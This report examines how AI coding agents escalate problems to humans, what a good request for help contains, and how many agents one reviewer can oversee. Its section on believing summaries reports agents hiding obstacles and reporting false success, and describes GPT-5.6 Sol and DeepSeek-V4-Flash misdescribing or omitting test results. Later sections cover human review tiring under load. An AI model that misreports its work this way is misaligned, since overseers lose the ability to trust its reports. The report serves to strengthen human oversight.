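The tool also caused some premature handoffs, in which an agent escalates before trying reasonable steps that could have solved the problem. In 816 runs, the agent's connection failed twice and then recovered. Agents escalated in ten of these runs, nine with GPT-5.6 Terra and one with Kimi K2.5. All ten ended without a fix, although the agents only had to try again. Terra's success rate on temporary faults fell from 70.1% to 63.7%, but the drop was not statistically significant.

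All ten escalations came in runs where the failure first appeared in the file-editing tool. Terra gave up in nine of the 15 runs where its first failure was in the editor, and in none where it was on the command line. The agents' earlier choices determined which tool failed first, so this doesn't prove that the editor caused the escalations. Still, a team can check the editor before changing an agent's general willingness to escalate.

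Ten runs out of 816 is only 1.2%, but temporary faults may be far more common than persistent ones in practice. Suppose a team's agents meet 1,000 brief connection failures and ten persistent barriers in a month. At the rates in the experiment, they would file about 12 premature tickets and seven needed ones, so 37% of the tickets would need a human. The software could prevent many of the premature tickets by retrying automatically before it accepts a ticket.

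### A reminder for a model that ignored the tool

Qwen3-Coder 30B rarely used the escalation tool, so Chen and colleagues wrote a monitor program to remind it. The monitor checks the agent's tool output for fixed patterns. For example, if the agent can't edit a file, sees that another user owns it and then fails to change its permissions, the monitor lists these three facts in one message. The message also prompts the agent to consider what work is still possible and offers a ticket with the errors and attempts already filled in. The agent can escalate or carry on.

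Chen and colleagues tested this on 102 tasks from another benchmark, SWE-bench Verified, with five persistent barriers each. The agent had the escalation tool in every run, and it escalated in 42.5% of runs with the reminder and 16.3% without it. After an escalation, a script removed the barrier and the agent continued with its remaining steps. The share of runs that ended in a correct repair rose from 7.6% to 21.8% with the reminder. This is the study's best evidence that asking for help is useful, because the agent had to finish the job after getting help.

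The benefit depended on whether the monitor recognised the fault. When the agent couldn't write to the source files, escalations rose from 4 to 79 out of 102 runs. When the agent had lost its connection, the monitor couldn't distinguish a lasting failure from a brief one, so it sent no reminders, and escalations went from 62 to 59.

Chen and colleagues also checked whether the monitor disrupted normal work. On 149 tasks without a fault, the agent solved 50.3% with the original software and 49.0% with the monitor. This result did not rule out a loss of three percentage points or more, which was the test they had set beforehand. But the monitor sent no reminders in these runs, so the difference of two tasks is probably chance. The monitor might still do harm on tasks where an ordinary, fixable error matches one of its patterns.

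### Were the tickets good enough?

Chen and colleagues had GPT-5.6 Terra rate whether 3,149 tickets from the persistent barriers gave the recipient enough information to start work. It rated 74.1% as sufficient and the rest as partly sufficient. The agents nearly always described the fault and the help they needed, but 35.7% of the tickets gave an incomplete account of the agent's progress, such as which changes it had saved and what it had tested.

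Models that filed many tickets didn't always write good ones. Kimi K2.5 escalated in 82.0% of its runs, but only 52.7% of its tickets were sufficient. Qwen3-Coder 30B rarely escalated, but 86.9% of its tickets were sufficient.

These ratings are less reliable than the step counts. No one has compared them with human ratings, and the judge, GPT-5.6 Terra, saw only the task and the ticket, so a complete but false account of the agent's progress could get full marks. The judge also gave its highest scores to its own tickets, rating 92.1% of them sufficient. It didn't know which model had written them, but it may prefer its own style. The finding about progress is easier to believe than the exact percentages, because the same gap appears in the tickets of all eight models.

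### Missing information and unheeded errors

HiL-Bench and ImpasseBench test different skills, and a model can be much better at one than the other. Both studies tested Gemini 3.1 Pro. With the escalation tool, it filed a ticket in 93.7% of the ImpasseBench runs with persistent barriers, but it resolved only 36% of the blockers in HiL-Bench's software tasks. The tasks and instructions differed, so the numbers aren't directly comparable, but the large gap suggests that an agent that reports a locked file can't be relied on to report an unclear requirement.

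The difference makes sense because a locked file produces an error every time the agent tries to write to it, while an unclear requirement may produce no error, as in the earlier example of removing inactive users. When a file is locked, the agent already has the information it needs and has to act on it, but when a requirement is unclear, it first has to realise that information is missing.

A remedy for one problem may therefore do little for the other. The monitor matches error messages, and an undefined "quick pit stop" doesn't produce any. For missing requirements, the available evidence favours clearer instructions about when to ask, training, and newer models. Simply giving the original HiL-Bench models a question tool helped them much less than the escalation tool helped the most persistent models in ImpasseBench.

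### Tests with planted problems

Researchers have to plant problems to know when an agent should have asked, but this changes how common and how serious the problems are. HiL-Bench excludes gaps with an obvious default, but many gaps in ordinary work have one, and an agent should fill those without asking. An agent trained to do well on HiL-Bench might ask about details it should settle itself, such as the wording of a button. ImpasseBench includes tasks without faults, and adding the escalation tool made no clear difference to how many of those the agents solved (60.8% without it and 61.3% with it). But it has six kinds of persistent barrier and only two kinds of temporary fault, which is unlikely to match the mix any team actually faces.

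Neither benchmark measures how questions affect the person who answers them. HiL-Bench's simulated colleague doesn't lose patience, however many questions the agent asks. In the main ImpasseBench experiment, nobody answers the agent, because a ticket ends the run. High scores therefore show that an agent can find gaps or report barriers, but not that a developer would still read its questions after a month.

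A team could learn more by testing its agent on 100 past tasks that developers completed without needing to clarify anything, after removing one essential fact from ten of them. The ten altered tasks would show how many gaps the agent misses. The other 90 would show how often it interrupts someone unnecessarily, which HiL-Bench can't measure because none of its tasks is fully specified.

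## What should a request for help say?

Three of the 100 messages in the earlier example were sent because of missing access. Suppose one of them reads "Task failed, please advise." The developer needs to act on it, so it counts towards alert precision. But first she has to open the session, find the error among the tool calls and work out how far the agent got. If she is busy, she may reply "try again", which won't fix a missing login.

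### Eight things to include

A person can answer a request for help without rereading the session if the request includes eight pieces of information. Leaving out any one of them makes a particular mistake more likely.

| What the request should give | Likely mistake without it |
| :- | :- |
| The decision wanted | She takes the message for a status notice and doesn't reply |
| Why the agent can't make it | She tells the agent to try harder when it lacks permission |
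| What the agent has tried | She suggests something that has already failed |
| What is finished, and what the agent has verified | She releases work that nobody has tested, or has the agent do it again |
| The options and their consequences | She approves the only option she sees, although a safer one exists |
| The agent's recommendation | She spends time repeating an analysis that the agent has already done |
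| The deadline | She answers too late, or drops urgent work for a question that could have waited |
| What happens without a reply | She thinks the agent is waiting when it has gone ahead, or the reverse |

Agents seem to have particular trouble describing their progress, since more than a third of the ImpasseBench tickets gave an incomplete account of it. Listing the options may make it easier for the human to refuse. Claude Code users reject far more plans than permission prompts, possibly because a plan gives them more to object to.

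A recommendation can save time, but it can also do harm. Mitchell and colleagues cite research on anchoring, in which people are more likely to agree with an AI system's decision if they see it before forming their own. The request should therefore list the options before the recommendation. For a decision as serious as deleting accounts, the software could hide the recommendation until the person deciding has made a first choice.

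Small questions don't need all eight items. To choose the wording of a button, the human needs only the question, two suggestions and a note of which one the agent will use if she doesn't answer.

### The alert, rewritten

In this version of the missing-access case, the agent has fixed a bug that sent some customers duplicate invoices. It wants to test the fix on the staging database, a copy of the company's live data. Instead of "Task failed, please advise", it could send this:

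> Can you give me read access to the staging database until 5 pm? I need an answer by 3 pm to get the invoice fix into tonight's release. The database rejected my login twice, first at 11:40 (link to log), and the project's documentation says that only you can grant access. I found an administrator's password in a settings file and have not used it. The fix is finished and saved on its own branch (link to changes). It passes the project's 48 tests (link to test run), but I have not tested it on real invoices. I recommend granting access, which would let me see customers' names and addresses; testing would take about 20 minutes. You could instead release the fix without this test, which might break some older invoices, or leave it out tonight, so some customers would get duplicate invoices for another week. If you don't reply by 3 pm, I will leave the fix out of tonight's release and keep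 the branch as it is.

This request takes about a minute to read, and its opening question is short enough for a phone notification. From the sentence about the password, she learns that the agent has stayed within its authority and that someone has left a password where it shouldn't be.

### Structured handoffs in hospitals

The best evidence that a standard list of contents can prevent mistakes comes from shift handovers between hospital doctors. In *Changes in Medical Errors after Implementation of a Handoff Program*, Starmer, Spector and colleagues (2014) studied a format called I-PASS at nine paediatric training programmes in the United States and Canada. The letters stand for illness severity, patient summary, action list, situation awareness and contingency plans, and synthesis by the receiver, in which the incoming doctor repeats back the main points.

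At each site, the researchers measured errors for six months, introduced the programme over the next six, and then measured again at the same time of year. Research nurses searched the records of 10,740 admissions for possible errors. Two doctors then classified each incident without knowing whether it came from before or after the change.

| Per 100 admissions | Before | After |
| :- | -: | -: |
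| All medical errors | 24.5 | 18.8 |
| Preventable harm to patients | 4.7 | 3.3 |
| Harm that was not preventable | 3.0 | 2.8 |
| Medication errors | 12.0 | 11.1 |

Errors fell by 23% and preventable harm by 30%. Spoken handoffs took 2.5 minutes per patient, up from 2.4, so the doctors included more without spending noticeably longer. Harm that better communication couldn't have prevented stayed about the same, which suggests patients hadn't become easier to treat.

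The study had no comparison group of hospitals that kept their old handoffs over the same period, so Starmer and colleagues accept that it can't prove the programme caused the improvement. The results also varied between sites. Errors fell significantly at six of the nine sites and rose at one from 22.1 to 26.0 per 100 admissions, though that rise could be chance. The largest fall was from 54.0 to 29.8, and without that site the overall reduction would have been about 17%. Medication errors, which made up nearly half of all errors at the start, hardly changed.

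The programme also trained doctors through a two-hour workshop, role-played handoffs and feedback from senior staff who watched them work, and this training may have mattered more than the format. Better handoffs also don't always lead to measurably better results for patients. *Sustained Improvement in Quality of Patient Handoffs After Orthopaedic Surgery I-PASS Intervention* (Stenquist, Yeung and colleagues, 2022) found that eight of nine targeted elements were still better 18 months later, but readmissions and urinary infections did not change significantly.

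Readers should not expect a message template to cut coding errors by 23%, because a request for help differs from a medical handoff. A doctor at a handoff expects the information, has the same training as the person giving it, and can ask questions on the spot. A developer gets the request while doing something else, and only has to make one decision rather than take over the whole task.

The synthesis step could still be useful. If she replies "yes" to a message with three options, the agent may not know which one she means. Before it continues, it could write its interpretation of her reply in the session, such as "Read access until 5 pm, testing now". She wouldn't have to respond, but she could correct a misunderstanding if she was still looking at the screen.

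### Changing how a warning looks

A clear request can still go unread if it looks like earlier ones. In *How Polymorphic Warnings Reduce Habituation in the Brain*, Anderson, Kirwan and colleagues scanned people's brains while they looked at computer security warnings. Activity in the areas that process vision dropped sharply the second time a warning appeared. The drop was smaller for "polymorphic" warnings, which changed their appearance. In *What Do We Really Know about How Habituation to Warnings Occurs*, Vance, Kirwan and colleagues (2017) found that this advantage lasted throughout a five-day experiment.

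*Tuning Out Security Warnings* (Vance, Jenkins and colleagues, 2018) added a three-week field experiment because brain activity doesn't show whether people make safer choices. The researchers built an app store and asked students to download and rate three apps each weekday. Before each download, a warning listed what the app would be allowed to do. The researchers told the students to reject any app that requested one of four permissions, such as deleting their photos or charging their credit card. The students had to pass a quiz on these first.

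The warning's design stayed the same for 55 students and changed each time for the other 47, using 16 variations, half of them animated. Both groups initially rejected 87% of the forbidden apps. After three weeks, the rate was 55% with the fixed design and 76% with the changing one, so varying the design prevented about two-thirds of the decline. Students with the changing design were still becoming less careful, though, and the experiment ended there, so it's unknown whether the benefit would have lasted longer.

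Students paid less attention to the fixed design over time, even though it listed different permissions for each app. Specific wording, like that in the rewritten alert, may therefore not be enough to hold attention if the box around it always looks the same.

The experiment probably overstates how well the method would work for permission prompts. About 37% of the warnings contained a forbidden permission, so the students had good reason to read them, and they saw fewer than five a day. A developer may get many more prompts, nearly all of them harmless, so she could notice a new colour and still assume the prompt is harmless. None of the apps did any damage, so some students may have decided that the warnings didn't matter. Vance and colleagues acknowledge this, but point out that it applied equally to both groups.

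Requests can keep a standard list of contents while their design changes. For example, the decision can always come first while the colour or symbol around it varies. A team could also reserve one striking design for commands that delete data, so that people could recognise those requests by sight. The experiment didn't test this use of design, which differs from random variation.

### Questions with a default answer

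For smaller decisions, the agent can offer a few answers and state which one it will use if nobody replies. The draft Collaborative Human-Agent Protocol (CHAP) from June 2026 has a message type for this called a whisper. In an example by Shahid and colleagues, an employee asks a company's chatbot whether parental leave covers adoption, and the policy doesn't say. The chatbot sends the personnel team a question with four parts:

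- the question, which is whether to treat adoption the same as a biological birth
- three possible answers: yes, no, or decide case by case
- a deadline of 5 pm
- a default, which is to decide case by case

Someone can answer with one tap, and the chatbot saves the answer so it doesn't have to ask again. In the sample code, it saves only answers that a person gave, so a default used when nobody replies doesn't become company policy. A careless tap would still become policy, so someone should review the saved answers from time to time.

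Claude Code's multiple-choice questions are similar, but the work stops until the developer replies, whereas a whisper's deadline and default let the agent continue. The example whisper has no separate place for what the agent has tried or what it recommends, so it suits a quick choice better than the missing-access case. For harder cases, CHAP lets an agent decline to decide and state the type of reason, such as insufficient evidence, conflicting policies or a limit on its authority.

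CHAP is a proposal whose two reference implementations pass the same tests of the message format. Shahid and colleagues list evaluation in real use as future work, and nobody has shown that people answer whispers faster or more accurately than ordinary questions.

### When silence counts as an answer

If a request includes a default, the agent acts on it when the developer doesn't reply by the deadline, although she may be asleep or her phone may be holding the message for a later summary. Suppose there is a 40% chance that she misses the deadline and a 20% chance that the default is wrong. The expected loss is then 8% of the time lost to a wrong choice. With the invented figures used earlier, that is about 10 minutes for choosing a database and 160 minutes for deleting accounts.

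A default that lets the agent act is therefore safe only if she can easily undo the result. If she can't, the agent should hold the action by default, as in the rewritten alert, which keeps the fix out of the release. She can still release the fix the next day, but she can't recall incorrect invoices once they have gone out.

Some choices are reversible only for a while. If the company keeps backups for 30 days, the developer can restore a deleted account only within that time. The agent should tell her how to undo a default choice and by when, and the software should repeat this in the next digest so that she hears about the choice while she can still reverse it.

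Waiting can also do harm. If an agent finds that someone is using a stolen password, doing nothing until the developer wakes up could be the worst option. The agent should instead contact a second person or take a step the team has approved in advance, such as disabling the password.

A developer may also learn not to answer questions that come with a default. If the defaults are usually acceptable, ignoring the questions is easiest, and she may keep ignoring them when a default is wrong. A team can watch for this by recording unanswered questions separately from approved defaults and counting how many defaults it later reverses.

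### Can she believe the summary?

Everything in the rewritten alert comes from the agent, and agents sometimes describe their own work wrongly. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) cites an analysis by Tang and colleagues of 20,574 real coding sessions, in which inaccurate self-reporting made up 22.58% of the episodes where an agent departed from what the developer wanted. The figure is a share of those episodes, not of all reports. It also leaves out false reports that nobody noticed, because Tang and colleagues studied problems that developers had raised themselves, according to *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026).

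Agents have misreported missing access. Guo and colleagues, cited in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity*, gave agents tasks that were impossible because a file was missing or a tool was broken. They found that agents would hide the obstacle and report success. When an agent reports success instead of requesting access, the developer doesn't know to grant it.

*AgentSWE* (2026), a benchmark in which coding agents build other agents, shows how such reports can go wrong. It compared each final report with the record of what the agent had done, and counted a claim as unsupported only if the record contradicted it. One part of the benchmark had six unsupported reports, four of which said code worked when its final version had never been run. In one of these, GPT-5.6 Sol reported that its finished program produced the required output in both test cases, but the file it delivered differed from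 every version it had run. In another part, DeepSeek-V4-Flash left out four cases in which it had recorded that its final version performed worse.

*Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports* points out that an agent can complete a task and still misdescribe what it observed or what its files contain. An agent's plan can also misdescribe what it will do, yet Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which experienced developers treated the plan as a "faithful proxy" for the agent's actions. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026) therefore treats both the plan and the final report as text to compare with the log of tool calls.

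For this reason, the rewritten alert links to the changes, the test run and the log of failed logins. Better still, the software could fill in some facts itself. It could take the number of passed tests directly from the test run and check that the code hasn't changed since. That check would have caught the mismatch in GPT-5.6 Sol's report.

Links can't prevent every error. Shahid and colleagues state that CHAP can't stop an agent from inventing a citation or a person from approving something unread. Links also can't reveal omissions, because if the agent doesn't mention a failed test, there is no sentence to link from. The software could expose some omissions by adding its own list of commands that failed and have not succeeded since. In the missing-access case, that list would show the rejected login even if the agent had written that everything was finished.

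## How many requests can one person handle, and how does a team notice overload?

If a coding agent works for 25 minutes between requests and each request takes the developer five minutes, she can handle requests from five other agents while the first one works. She can therefore keep at most six agents going.

Researchers who study people supervising several robots call this number fan-out. In *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, Olsen and Goodrich calculate it from two quantities. Neglect time is how long a robot keeps working acceptably without attention, and interaction effort is roughly how long a person spends on it each time it needs attention.

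fan-out = (interaction effort + neglect time) ÷ interaction effort

In the example, that is 30 ÷ 5 = 6 agents. Each agent takes a sixth of the developer's time, so six agents take all of it. If she wants half the day for her own work, the limit is three.

Agents that run for longer don't necessarily raise the limit. Anthropic (2025) reported in *How AI is transforming work at Anthropic* that Claude Code had gone from about 10 actions between human inputs to about 20 within six months. If an agent ran for 50 minutes between requests instead of 25, and each request still took five minutes, the developer could supervise 11 agents. But if twice as much work takes twice as long to review, the limit stays at six (60 ÷ 10). Olsen and Goodrich similarly point out that a robot that runs for a long time but needs its instructions in formal logic could take more of the user's attention overall. They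 add that slowing a robot down increases its neglect time, so a high fan-out doesn't always mean that more work gets done.

Needless alerts reduce the number of agents one person can supervise. Wijesoma, Acosta Calderon and colleagues (2010) point out in *On the Redefinition of Fan Out Metric for Human Robot Interactions* that the standard estimate assumes ideal conditions and ignores false alarms. If each of the developer's agents also sends five needless alerts per 30-minute cycle, and each alert takes her a minute, every agent needs ten minutes of her time per cycle. She can then supervise three agents instead of six.

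### Why the real limit is lower

The estimate of six assumes that each request arrives just as the developer finishes the last one. Real requests arrive irregularly, so sometimes she has nothing to answer and sometimes three agents are waiting. The table treats the 25 and five minutes as averages. It comes from a standard queueing model in which both times follow exponential distributions and she answers one request at a time.

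| Agents | Share of her time spent answering | Average wait before she starts on a request | Average number of agents working |
| -: | -: | -: | -: |
| 2 | 32% | 0.8 minutes | 1.6 |
| 4 | 60% | 3.2 minutes | 3.0 |
| 6 | 81% | 7.1 minutes | 4.0 |
| 8 | 93% | 13.0 minutes | 4.6 |

With six agents, the developer is free of requests for about a fifth of the day, yet the average request waits seven minutes. Her free time comes in scattered gaps that are hard to use for her own work. Going from six agents to eight nearly doubles the wait and raises the average number of agents working at once by only 0.6.

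Switching between agents takes time too. If she needs two minutes to remember what an agent was doing, each request takes seven minutes instead of five, and the limit falls to 4.6 even with perfect turn-taking.

A later formula includes the time that robots spend waiting. Crandall and Cummings (2007), in *Identifying Predictive Metrics for Supervisory Control of Multiple Robots*, give it as

fan-out = neglect time ÷ (interaction time + wait time) + 1

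With the seven-minute wait from the table, this gives about three agents. In *Predicting Controller Capacity in Remote Supervision of Multiple Unmanned Vehicles*, Cummings and Mitchell (2008) found that including waits lowered the predicted capacity of drone operators by up to 67%. Most of the waiting happened because operators had lost track of the situation. Even when the drones were highly automated and operators stepped in only for exceptions, predicted capacity fell by 36%. A 67% reduction would cut six agents to two, and a 36% reduction would cut them to about four. The comparison is loose because the drones were simulated, but a coding agent can similarly sit idle because nobody noticed its prompt.

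Crandall and Cummings also tested the formulas on people. Twelve participants guided two, four, six or eight simulated robots through a maze in eight-minute sessions, collecting objects and trying to get every robot out before the maze blew up. For each object, the participant had to find a city on a map, which stood in for a visual check that a robot couldn't do alone. People collected more objects as the number of robots rose to six, but didn't collect more with eight than with six. They also left more robots in the maze with six or eight than with two or four. The best team size was between four and six robots, depending on how much a lost robot matters.

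In this experiment, interactions were about two seconds shorter with eight robots than with two, although Olsen and Goodrich had expected each interaction to take more effort as the number of robots grew. However, people became worse at choosing which robot to help next.

None of the four formulas that Crandall and Cummings tested reliably predicted the best number of robots for one person. The Olsen and Goodrich formula gave higher answers when the measurements came from larger robot teams, partly because people with only two robots kept interfering with the robots, which shortened the neglect times. The version with wait times gave more consistent answers, but they were too low. A software team therefore can't measure a developer with two agents and calculate how she would cope with eight. It can use the formula to rule out plans that are clearly impossible, then add agents gradually and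 watch what happens.

### Companies where people run many agents

Supervising several agents is already normal at the companies that make them. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) found that only 10.7% of Codex users inside OpenAI kept to one workflow at a time, and that 28.6% managed five or more agents at once at some point. The second figure may include people who did so only once, so it is weak evidence of how many agents people manage on a typical day.

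Anthropic published a report on its own workforce in October 2026. By August, the agents that employees directed ran for about six times as many hours as the employees worked, and 19 times as many in research teams, according to Financial Express' *From AI agents to IPO ambitions*. *Anthropic сократила джуниор-специалистов среди технических сотрудников с 27% до 9%* (2026), a Russian account of the report, notes that these are hours of computing and tool use, so they don't measure useful work. It adds that reading everything from interactive Claude sessions could take more than half of the working week in some teams. One engineer described facing "an army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention", according to NDTV's *Entry-Level Tech Hiring Is Slowing At Anthropic. Its Report Explains Why*.

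Claude spends about 80% of interactive session time waiting for a human, according to TechRadar's *Anthropic says its workforce has been getting older*. This doesn't necessarily mean people are overloaded, because a developer with one agent would produce the same figure if she read and typed for four minutes after every minute of the agent's work. Sessions left open after the work is finished could also raise it. The estimate of reading time is better evidence of a limit, because it compares the work to be checked with the hours available. Neither company's figures show whether people with five agents miss more mistakes than people with one.

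### Which request should she answer first?

Wang and colleagues report that some Anthropic employees have built tools to sort competing requests from their agents. Wang and colleagues also prove that no score calculated from one task alone can always put the right question first, because the best choice depends on what else is waiting. For example, if a tool ranks requests by how urgent each task is and how likely the agent is to find the answer itself, a developer who answers the highest score first can still start with the wrong question.

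In one example, each agent has finished everything except the part that depends on one missing answer. A search costs 0.01 and determines whether the answer is in the records. Sending a question and answering it cost 0.05 each, and the human can answer one question per period.

| Task | Cost of each period of delay | Chance that the answer is in the records |
| :- | -: | -: |
| A | 4 | 75% |
| B | 1 | 10% |
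| C | 0.5 | 0% |

If only A and B are waiting, the human should answer A while B searches. The first period adds 5 for delay, 0.10 for A's question and answer, and 0.01 for B's search. B's search has a 90% chance of failing, in which case B needs another period and an answer, which adds 1.10. The expected total is 5.11 + 0.9 × 1.10 = 6.10. If the human answers B while A searches, A's search has a 25% chance of failing, which would add 4.10, so the expected total is 5.11 + 0.25 × 4.10, or about 6.14.

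When C is also waiting, the human should answer B first.

| Tasks waiting | Total cost if A is first | If B is first | If C is first |
| :- | -: | -: | -: |
| A and B | **6.10** | 6.14 | n/a |
| A, B and C | 7.65 | **7.36** | 7.86 |

Answering A first leaves a 90% chance that B and C will both still need the human, one after the other. Answering B first leaves only a 25% chance that A and C both will, because A will probably find its own answer. A score calculated for each task separately must rank A and B the same way in both situations, so it has to be wrong in one of them. Here, though, the wrong order is less than 1% worse with two tasks and about 4% worse with three.

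Wang and colleagues propose the Pairwise Coordination Policy, which takes the other tasks into account. It calculates the delay penalty each task would have if it were the only one needing the human, then adds a penalty for each pair of tasks that must share her time. For example, if she is available half the time and two blocked tasks have delay penalties of 4 and 1 per period, the less urgent task waits two extra periods on average, so the pair adds 2 to the total. In each period, the policy chooses the plan with the lowest estimated total.

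They compared it with simpler policies on 864 synthetic cases of three or four tasks. The table shows how much each policy's cost exceeded the lowest possible.

| Policy | Average | Worst case |
| :- | -: | -: |
| Pairwise policy | 0.07% | 1.87% |
| Same method without the charges for pairs | 1.24% | 21.0% |
| Always ask, most urgent task first | 30.9% | 236.2% |
| Finish other work, search once, then ask | 43.1% | 138.3% |
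| Always ask, in random order | 58.8% | 330.9% |

Most of the improvement over the simple rules comes from weighing, for each agent, whether to search for an answer or ask the human, which the second policy also does. In these small groups, the charges for pairs saved only another 1.1% on average. In larger simulations, the saving from these charges rose from 2.3% with four tasks to 12.1% with 48. The charges make agents search more and ask less, because an agent that finds its own answer leaves the human free to help the others.

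The policy relies on an estimate of how often the human is available. When Wang and colleagues set this estimate 20 percentage points too low, the version without the charges did slightly better. They also tested the policies with language-model agents on groups of four purchasing tasks, with a script in place of the human. When the human was available a quarter of the time and searches were expensive, the charges saved 11.2% on average, but there were only ten groups and the saving varied widely between them (a standard deviation of 27.2%). When searches were expensive but the human was always available, the charges saved nothing. Where searching is cheap, a developer with four agents would therefore probably gain more from letting them search before they ask than from a sophisticated ranking of their questions.

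### When more review lets more danger through

Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, simulated a reviewer whose answers get worse as questions accumulate. The test set had 125 possible coding-agent actions. Fixed rules and an AI model gave each action a risk score. Actions above a threshold went to the reviewer, and the rest ran automatically. Turan had labelled 83 of the actions as needing approval or a block, and counted these as dangerous.

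The simulated reviewer's reliability, meaning the chance of catching a dangerous action, depends on the number of reviews so far, *n*, and on a capacity, *C*:

reliability = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, *n* − *C*))

A reviewer with a capacity of 25 catches every dangerous action up to the 25th review. Reliability then drops by two percentage points per review, reaching 60% at the 45th and 20% at the 65th, and stays at 20% after that. Turan varied the threshold to find which escalation rate let the fewest dangerous actions through.

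| Reviewer's capacity | Best share of actions to escalate | Dangerous actions let through at that share | Dangerous actions let through if everything is escalated |
| -: | -: | -: | -: |
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

A reviewer with a capacity of 25 who gets all 125 actions does about 60 of the reviews at the lowest reliability. Escalating only 64% of the actions reduces the load to 80 reviews, with about 16 at the lowest reliability. Some dangerous actions then run without review, but an exhausted reviewer checking all 125 would have let more through.

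Turan assumed the decline rather than measuring it, and chose the slope of 0.02 and the floor of 0.2. Turan states that the result follows directly from assuming a reviewer who tires. If a reviewer caught the same share of dangerous actions all day, escalating more actions could never let more dangerous ones through. Testers in Anthropic's experiment did refuse fewer dangerous commands late in a session, but they refused about 17% at the start, whereas Turan's reviewer starts by catching 100%. The formula also leaves out recovery during breaks, and two-thirds of the actions in the test set are dangerous, far more than in ordinary work.

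A team should therefore use the simulation as a reason to find out whether its own reviewers get worse as requests accumulate, and after how many requests, rather than copy the 64% or 72%.

### Measures of whether alerts still work

According to *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), one way systems with many agents fail is that oversight reaches its limit faster than people can intervene. A team could look for early signs of this in its ordinary records, although each measure can mislead.

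| Measure | Possible sign of trouble | What it can hide |
| :- | :- | :- |
| Share of alerts that lead to action | It falls | Approvals given by reflex, if the team counts them as action |
| Time to answer | It rises, or falls below the time needed to read the request | A few urgent requests that waited for hours |
| Share of requests that expire unanswered | It rises | Requests that someone approved unread, which never expire |
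| Rejection rate for each type of message | It falls towards zero | Better agents, which give people less to reject |
| Missed escalations found later | They rise | The ones that nobody has found yet |

The share of alerts that lead to action estimates alert precision only if the team excludes approvals that didn't need the developer's judgement. A colleague could look for these in a random sample of approvals.

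Longer answer times suggest that requests are queueing, and very short ones suggest that nobody is reading them. The rewritten request for access to the staging database takes about a minute to read, so someone who grants it after three seconds has almost certainly not read it. The median doesn't show how slow the slowest answers are, so the team should look at the slowest tenth separately.

The team should count expired requests separately from questions that an agent withdrew because it found the answer itself.

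An overall rejection rate can hide a large change in how often a team rejects one type of message. Suppose a team gets 1,000 permission prompts and 50 plans a month, and rejects 3% of the prompts and 39% of the plans, the rates Anthropic reports for Claude Code users. Its overall rejection rate is 4.7%. If the team stops reading plans properly and rejects only 10% of them, the overall rate falls to 3.3%, a change that is easy to overlook. The number of alerts per hour, which industrial plants monitor, wouldn't change.

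Missed escalations are the hardest to count because the number found depends on how carefully people look. A team that starts investigating its failures more carefully will find more missed escalations even if its agents are improving. Checking the same number of randomly chosen sessions each month, including ones in which the agent asked nothing, would make the counts comparable. If the agent failed to ask a question it should have asked in 2 of 50 sessions, the team can roughly estimate that 4% of all sessions include a missed escalation.

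### Planting harmless tests

None of these measures directly shows whether the developer would notice a dangerous request, but the team can test this by planting a fake one. The software shows her a request to run a harmful command, such as deleting the live database, and does not run the command, whatever she answers. Anthropic's experiment used the same idea, and a team could run such tests routinely with its own developers and its own kinds of request.

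A small number of tests gives only a rough estimate of the catch rate. If developers catch 3 of 20 planted requests, the rate is 15%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 5% to 36%. Catching 30 of 200 gives the same rate and narrows the interval to about 11% to 21%. Even catching all 20 of 20 is compatible with a true rate of about 84%.

Changes in this rate are even harder to detect. If the team catches 12 of 20 in March and 8 of 20 in April, the rate has fallen from 60% to 40%, but chance could easily produce a difference that large. To have an 80% chance of detecting a real fall of that size, the team would need about 100 tests in each period.

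Few developers could take 20 tests a month without changing how they work. Someone who gets 12 alerts a day sees about 250 a month, so the tests would make up 8% of them. She might start looking for tests, and her catch rate would then overstate how well she does when real danger is rare. Each test is also, in effect, another false alarm that takes up her time.

If five people share the 20 tests, each gets only four a month, and the total can hide large differences between them. Three catches out of 20 could mean that one developer caught three of her four and nobody else caught any. Results from the same person also tend to be alike, so the interval understates the uncertainty.

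The software should schedule the tests at random times so that the team can fairly compare early and late ones. The team should also plant some harmless requests that look alarming, because otherwise a developer who refuses everything would get a perfect score. Turan's test set includes a good example, a command that deletes a project's folder of downloaded packages, which anyone can download again.

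Developers should know that the team runs such tests, but not when. Managers shouldn't use the results to punish anyone, because with four tests a month, one person's score is mostly luck, and a developer who fears a bad score may start refusing safe requests. No published study appears to have followed a software team that routinely uses planted tests, so it is unknown whether the tests also help people stay attentive.

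### Matching the remedy to the cause

When the catch rate falls, the team can look for the cause by comparing results across message types, times of day and numbers of waiting requests.

If developers approve one type of request without checking it even when they aren't busy, they have probably learned that it rarely matters. The remedy is to send fewer of those alerts, by writing a standing rule for them or moving them to a log. Running fewer agents would help less, because each remaining alert would be just as likely to be unnecessary.

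If developers handle requests well when one is waiting and badly when four are, they have too much to do at once, and the team should reduce the number of agents per person. In the queueing example, going from six agents to four cuts the average wait from 7.1 minutes to 3.2, but on average one fewer agent is working. A less drastic first step is to stop agents from starting new tasks while several requests are waiting.

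A third pattern, a decline over the day regardless of how many requests are waiting, suggests tiredness. Breaks or rotation should help. Under Turan's formula, with a capacity of 25 and the dangerous actions spread evenly, one person reviewing all 125 actions would miss about 52% of the dangerous ones, while two people sharing them would miss about 23%. These figures depend on the assumed decline and ignore the time the second person needs to learn what the agents are doing. Rotation won't help much with needless alerts, because the new reviewer will soon learn to ignore them too.

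Developers may also miss planted requests from the start of the day, as most of Anthropic's testers did early in their sessions. Rest and a shorter queue can't fix that, so the team should try training and clearer requests. Until the catch rate improves, the team shouldn't rely on human approval to stop a dangerous command, and should run its agents where such a command can't reach anything valuable.
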